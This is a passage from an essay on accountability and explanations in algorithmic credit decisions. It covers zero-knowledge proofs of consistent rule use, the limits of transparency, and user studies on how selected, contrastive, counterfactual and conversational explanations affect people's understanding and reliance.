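1. Before it takes any applications, the lender publishes a commitment $A$ to its points table and pass mark.
2. When Ana applies, it makes a commitment $B$ to her data and a commitment $C$ to her result.
3. It sends her a zero-knowledge proof that the rules in $A$, applied to the data in $B$, give the result in $C$.
4. Ana's software checks the proof. If other applicants' proofs use the same $A$, the lender applied the same rules to them.
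5. If she sues, a court can order the lender to reveal the files and their opening keys. A substitute file would not match the commitment.

In symbols, the lender proves that it knows a policy $p$, data $x$ and keys $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ for which

$$A=\mathrm{Com}(p,k_1),\qquad B=\mathrm{Com}(x,k_2),\qquad C=\mathrm{Com}(p(x),k_3)$$

where $\mathrm{Com}$ is the procedure that computes a commitment. The lender could give Ana $k_2$ and $k_3$ along with her own data and result, so that she could check those while the table stayed secret. The Austrian expert wanted a list of other people's scores for a similar purpose. Proofs like these could show that a company used one rule throughout without exposing anyone else's data.

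But the proof establishes only what Kroll and his co-authors call procedural regularity, which means that the organisation fixed its rules in advance and applied them consistently. The rules could still be unfair and the data could still be wrong. The lender could prove that it had scored Ana correctly without mentioning that it had cut her limit. The same tools can prove some other facts, such as that an applicant's score would not have changed if their gender had been different.

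A lender could also use these tools to prove that it chose the reasons in each letter by a fixed method, without publishing the method. A regulator would still need to see the method, because a fixed method could favour the lender in every letter.

These proofs would be easy to produce for a five-factor table. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to secret court orders for surveillance and reports that they run efficiently. Proofs about machine learning are harder to produce. One method for proving that a model was properly trained, described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, needs less computing and has yet to scale beyond logistic regression, according to its designers. Logistic regression is a simple kind of model, not very different from a points table. Proving a single output is easier than proving the training. In 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove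 one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, its developers reported. At that speed, a lender could prove the decisions that applicants disputed, but proving every decision would be expensive.

### The limits of looking inside

More broadly, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that seeing inside a system is enough to understand or control it. They describe ten limits of transparency, several of which apply to the cases above. An organisation can release so much material that readers miss the important part. Disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. Seeing a system at one moment doesn't show how it changes. Exposing what a powerful organisation does may also change nothing if nobody can make it respond.

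They recommend examining the people, institutions and data that a system connects, as well as the system's inner workings. This is good advice in Ana's case, because the limit cut appears only in the card department's records.

Ananny and Crawford offer questions to ask about a system rather than a rule for what its owner must disclose. They accept that access to code may sometimes be necessary, and the New York DNA case supports this, since Adams found the dropped data by examining the code. He was also helping a defendant, and a court could make the laboratory answer. *Transparent to whom?* likewise concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

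### Who should see what

Trade secrecy is a fairly good reason not to publish a lender's whole model, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a court or examiner who must keep it confidential. *Pickett* and the European judgment both rely on such restricted access. Colorado's act doesn't require even restricted access for the person reviewing a decision, since it exempts source code and model weights.

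Kroll and colleagues argue that people are more likely to game a factor if it is easy to change and only loosely related to what the organisation wants to measure. Ana would find it hard to change her income just for an application, but she could lower her card utilisation by borrowing from her sister for a month. An applicant who really pays off debt because of a published table, however, has not cheated anyone and may have become a safer borrower. The danger is greater with tax audits, where a published list of warning signs would help people hide fraud.

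Privacy matters most for training data and decision logs, which contain other people's financial information. It does not justify withholding Ana's own records from her.

Ana would benefit most from seeing her five records, the points each one earned, the pass mark and a plain statement of what would have changed the result. She needs the source code only if she has an expert to read it. If she sues, that expert should be able to inspect the code, the full table and the logs under a protective order. An examiner should be able to run the model on many applications and follow the data into the lender's other systems.

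The case for full publication is strongest when a government uses software to decide who goes to prison or loses a benefit, because the public has a claim to know the rules it lives under. Even in these cases, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* reports that transparency efforts have moved away from disclosing source code and data.

### What would settle the question

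Researchers could build a realistic lending system and plant faults in it, such as a wrong record, a factor the law forbids, a step that silently drops data, and a pass mark that the lender changed after seeing the applications. They could then give different groups of reviewers:

- only the letters with reasons
- the letters and the right to ask what would have changed each result
- the source code alone
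- the code, weights, inputs and logs
- the running system, with no code.

The researchers would count the faults each group found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent. Applicants, lawyers working with experts, and bank examiners should all take part, because the material that helps one of them most may be useless to another. If examiners found as many faults by running the system as by reading its code, the case for publishing the code would be much weaker. If only the groups with code found the dropped data, the New York case would look less like an exception.

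The effect of gaming needs a separate test. A lender could publish its points table in some regions and keep it secret in others, then compare how accurately the scores predicted repayment over the next few years. A large drop in accuracy where the table was public would support the lenders' objection. If the scores were equally accurate in both groups of regions, gaming would be a poor reason to keep such tables secret.

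## Whether selected explanations help the people who receive them

An examiner can study a lender's code and logs for weeks. Ana will probably read one letter, and the case for selection assumes that a few well-chosen reasons will do her more good than a full account would. Researchers can test this, but an explanation can do someone good in at least four ways:

- **Understanding the decision.** Ana can say that better income or card utilisation would each have been enough, and that more time in her job would not.
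- **Predicting the system.** She can work out what the lender would decide if she got a raise or paid down her card.
- **Spotting errors or unfairness.** She notices that the lender has her start date wrong, or suspects that the lender's own actions lowered her score.
- **Feeling satisfied.** She thinks the letter answered her question.

A letter can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. "With 15 more points for income, you would have had the loan" might satisfy Ana and let her predict the effect of a raise, but it would not help her discover that a start date was wrong.

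### Fuller explanations of a music recommender

An early experiment supported complete accounts. For *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave each of 17 people with no computing background a personal playlist and paper sheets explaining why a program had chosen each song. The program found listeners with similar tastes, took artists from them, and picked songs using 100 decision trees (branching sets of simple rules).

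The researchers separately varied the sheets' completeness, or how much of the program they covered, and their soundness, or how accurately they described what they covered. The least complete sheets left out the overview of the process and showed five similar listeners instead of 15. The least sound ones replaced the 100 trees with a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. After each song, a researcher asked why the program had picked it, and the team scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10.

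Three of the four highest scores, including the top score of 8.4, came from people whose sheets were both accurate and complete. Most people whose sheets had medium levels of both scored near the bottom, although the team had expected those sheets to work best. People with accurate but incomplete sheets also scored poorly. Those with the most complete sheets were the most likely to think reading them was worth the effort.

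With four or five people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have produced much of this pattern. The researcher's repeated question also made everybody study the sheets, whereas a lender can't make people study a letter. Even the fullest sheets were selective, since they showed only four of the 100 trees, though the researchers had picked those four at random rather than to make a point.

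### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people can get better at predicting a model's output while getting worse at catching its mistakes. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 American online workers estimated the prices of New York flats using a model that considered either two factors or eight. Some could see how many dollars the model added for each bathroom or square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The two versions of the model gave the same prediction for nearly every flat.

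People who could see how the two-factor model worked were by far the best at guessing its predictions. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. People who could see all eight factors at work were the worst.

The researchers then showed everyone a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. The explanation showed people this figure, the source of the error, yet it kept them slightly closer to the model's price than people who could not see it, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. In a repeat with 750 people and lower prices, the gap was about 0.3.

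The researchers blame information overload, and the results of two changes to the procedure support that explanation. When 1,000 new participants priced the flats themselves before seeing the model, those who could see its workings corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, a line of text pointed out the unusual flats to some participants, and for them the harm from seeing the workings almost disappeared. That line was a selected explanation of the kind Hilton and Slugoski described, since it named what was abnormal. But it helped people who still had the full account, so the result doesn't show that a selected explanation can replace a full one.

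Longer calculations also make models harder to predict. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to run simple models by hand and to say how a small change in the input would affect the result. People's answers were less accurate when a model needed more operations. Ana's table needs only four additions and a comparison with the pass mark, so she could probably do the calculation. She might still overlook the most important line, and the lender could help by adding that her utilisation points had halved in two months.

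A more recent experiment suggests that it also matters whether people get an explanation all at once or in steps. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), 32 people read either a summary or a detailed account of the data behind a property recommendation tool, delivered in one of those two ways, and then wrote a critique of it. Detailed accounts given in steps led to the best critiques, and people found them about as easy as the summaries. Detailed accounts given all at once were not consistently better than summaries. The sample is again very small, but the result supports the British guidance's advice to give a short answer first and let people ask for more.

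### Answering what the reader had in mind

If the foil matters as much as Miller believes, an explanation should work better when it addresses the answer the reader expected. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of invented characters. For one character, a retired woman of 62 who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility, the AI recommended Pilates.

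A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates. A contrastive one said that many people would choose resistance training, and explained only the ways in which Pilates was better. The researchers predicted this popular answer with a model of how earlier participants had chosen without help. Other groups saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise or with the answer they had just given. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone. The table shows how they did on the last five, adjusted for how they did on the first five, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

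| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

Explanations that contrasted the decision with the predicted answer beat one-sided explanations by 0.35 standard deviations, a fairly small but statistically significant effect. Explanations that used a random exercise as the foil also mentioned only differences, but they did little better than one-sided ones. The benefit therefore seems to come more from choosing the right foil than from saying less, although the difference between the two foils was only marginally significant.

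None of the explanations protected people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the contrast gave participants only its bad option and a worse alternative to compare.

Buçinca and her colleagues expect their method to be most useful where there are many possible answers. A loan decision has only two, and Miller's theorem implies that contrasting refusal with approval would not narrow down the reasons for Ana's refusal. But applicants also have predictable false beliefs, such as that more time in the job would have been enough. A lender could show draft letters to a few hundred people, ask what they would do next, and revise the final version to correct their most common mistakes.

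### Letting people decide what to show

In *Selective Explanations* (2023), Lai, Zhang and colleagues let users or a panel of similar people influence what an explanation included. Participants judged whether film reviews were favourable, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its guess. In the selective version, a program used words that participants had marked beforehand to predict which highlighted words people would consider irrelevant, and greyed those out.

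In the second of two studies, which had 161 participants, some people saw randomly chosen reviews with a selection of highlights based on the panel's choices. They were 81.8 per cent accurate and accepted 31.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, while people who saw every highlight were 74.6 per cent accurate and accepted 44.4 per cent. But on a fixed set of 20 reviews, selection did not significantly improve accuracy in either study (the first had 118 participants). Most errors on the fixed set came from two reviews, so the choice of reviews may have hidden an effect. The researchers had also arranged for the AI to be wrong half the time, far more often than normal.

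The greying probably helped because it hid some of the AI's bad reasons. In one favourable review, for instance, the AI counted words such as "this" and "to" as negative. When the AI was wrong, greying raised the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer from 35.9 to 43.5 per cent.

Playing down factors that influenced the model but look irrelevant is useful to someone judging a film review. It would be a poor way to explain a refused application, because those factors might give the applicant the best grounds to complain. American credit law instead requires lenders to give their real reasons, even if these look irrelevant. Lai and colleagues acknowledge the tension between selecting reasons and describing the model faithfully, and recommend displays that keep the original explanation visible.

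Their first study also shows that people find it hard to say in advance what they want to see. Participants who typed relevant words from scratch gave 11 on average, and none of the ten most common words expressed criticism. The program then greyed out some useful words, including "best". Participants who instead corrected the AI's list approved 52 words on average and got a better selection. Applicants might likewise find it easier to react to a list of factors than to name the ones that interest them.

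### Counterfactuals for judges and applicants

Some American judges see a report with a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues added counterfactuals to these reports, showing which single change in a defendant's record would have changed the recommendation. They asked eight sitting judges to think aloud while deciding invented cases. The judges had served an average of 16 years and already used the score at work.

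All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts. One saw a counterfactual with one missed court date instead of two and thought the defendant now had only one. Once the researchers corrected them, the judges disregarded the counterfactuals because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Extra training for the last four judges made no difference. Only one judge could imagine using the information, for example by distrusting the score if one small change moved the recommendation several steps.

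In a real court, the first misunderstanding could lead a judge to detain somebody over a conviction that never happened. The second reaction was reasonable, because the defendant couldn't change their record before the hearing, whereas Ana can pay down her card and apply again. The study is therefore good evidence against assuming that experts will read counterfactuals correctly, but it is only weak evidence about applicants.

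Studies of ordinary users are more encouraging. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises research in which people generally found counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important factors, especially after an unfavourable decision. But counterfactuals that did not fit the person's needs could be worse than a list. Most of the technical work assumes that people prefer simpler explanations and smaller changes. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) set out to re-examine that assumption. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) had 41 people judge counterfactuals for realistic but invented credit applications over two days. It proposes a model of their choices that accounts for both the size of a change and whether it is acceptable at all.

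These judgements concern advice that nobody had to follow. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) provides a questionnaire for collecting such judgements, with the caveat that it measures only whether people think they could act on an explanation. Ana might rate "raise your income" highly and then find she can't do it.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Satisfaction is the easiest of the four outcomes to measure and the least reliable guide to the others. On the fixed set of film reviews, selection made people feel that they understood the AI better but did not make them more accurate. Lai and her colleagues did not test people's understanding of the model, so this result does not quite show that selection raises confidence without improving understanding. In the exercise study, how much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt. People who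 felt closer to the AI, a measure that included trust, were somewhat more likely to follow it when it was wrong. People who read about the property tool preferred the summaries, but those who received the details in steps produced the best critiques.

Conversation may widen the gap. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with an assistant that people could question. The assistant improved people's understanding and raised their trust, but they relied too much on the AI with either one, and more so when the assistant used a large language model. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something in more detail than they do. Ana is trying to challenge a decision, not make one with an AI's help, so this finding doesn't count against letting her ask follow-up questions.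 But it suggests that a fluent assistant could persuade her to accept a refusal she ought to question.

Selection does not always raise trust, though. In the music study, the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from people whose sheets covered every stage but reduced the choice of songs to one rule. One of them complained that loudness kept coming up in the sheets. Ana gets only one letter, so she sees no repetition that could make her suspicious.

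The same study is the only one of these experiments in which people judged whether anything was missing, and they judged poorly. On a 21-point scale, their ratings for accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on average. People whose sheets were complete but oversimplified wrongly rated them as slightly less complete than accurate. Every participant also assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs. Readers who can't tell a full list from a partial one are unlikely to notice that a lender has left something out.

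### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from differences in the tasks. Kulesza's participants had up to two hours to work out how a program operated, and extra detail helped. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants were pricing flats, and the details of how the model worked drew some of their attention away from the flats. Reading a refusal letter could resemble either task, depending on whether the applicant wants to challenge the decision or just find out what to do next.

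The format of an explanation may also matter less than other information people see. Cau and Spano compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model, in one study on loan approvals and another on job candidates. In both, the AI's confidence in its answer was the strongest predictor of how well participants did.

The participants differed from Ana most in their role. Nearly all were using a system to judge something else, and they were paid a few dollars whatever the outcome. None had been refused a loan. Ana knows her employment history better than the lender does, so she may spot an error that no online worker could. She also has a strong reason to read carefully, though disappointment might make her stop at the first line.

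### A trial with refused applicants

A field trial could settle much of this. A regulator would choose several lenders and randomly assign the people they refuse to receive one of these:

1. the present letter, with its principal reasons
2. a letter that also says what would and would not have been enough, and mentions any recent action by the lender that lowered the score
3. the applicant's records, the points for each and the pass mark
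4. the second letter, with the full table on request.

The researchers would record corrections, requests for review, reversed decisions, complaints and later approvals for two years, and should report each separately. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that people contest a decision to change a past result and follow advice to change a future one, and a letter could be good for one purpose and useless for the other. The researchers should also track repayment, to see whether people who raised their scores had become safer borrowers.

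A low number of corrections could mean that the records were accurate or that nobody noticed the mistakes, so the researchers would also have to check a random sample of files against payslips and bank statements to find out how many errors they contained. They could measure the remaining outcomes in a short telephone interview, asking people what would have changed the result, what the lender would decide in a similar case, and how satisfied they were with the letter.

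The trial would have to be large. To compare two letters, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of people who get an error corrected with each letter. The first two numbers set a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If the present letter leads to corrections for 2 per cent of applicants and a better one for 3 per cent, each group needs about 3,800 people, as many as took part in all four experiments on flat prices.

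If people with the second letter caught as many errors as people with the full table and were approved sooner, that would be strong evidence that a good selection helps applicants more than a complete account. If only people with the table caught the errors, every refused applicant should be able to get the table. The fourth group would show how many people ask for the table when that is the only way to get it. But the regulator would write or approve all four letters, so even if the second clearly worked best, that would be weak evidence about letters in which a lender chooses the reasons to suit itself.
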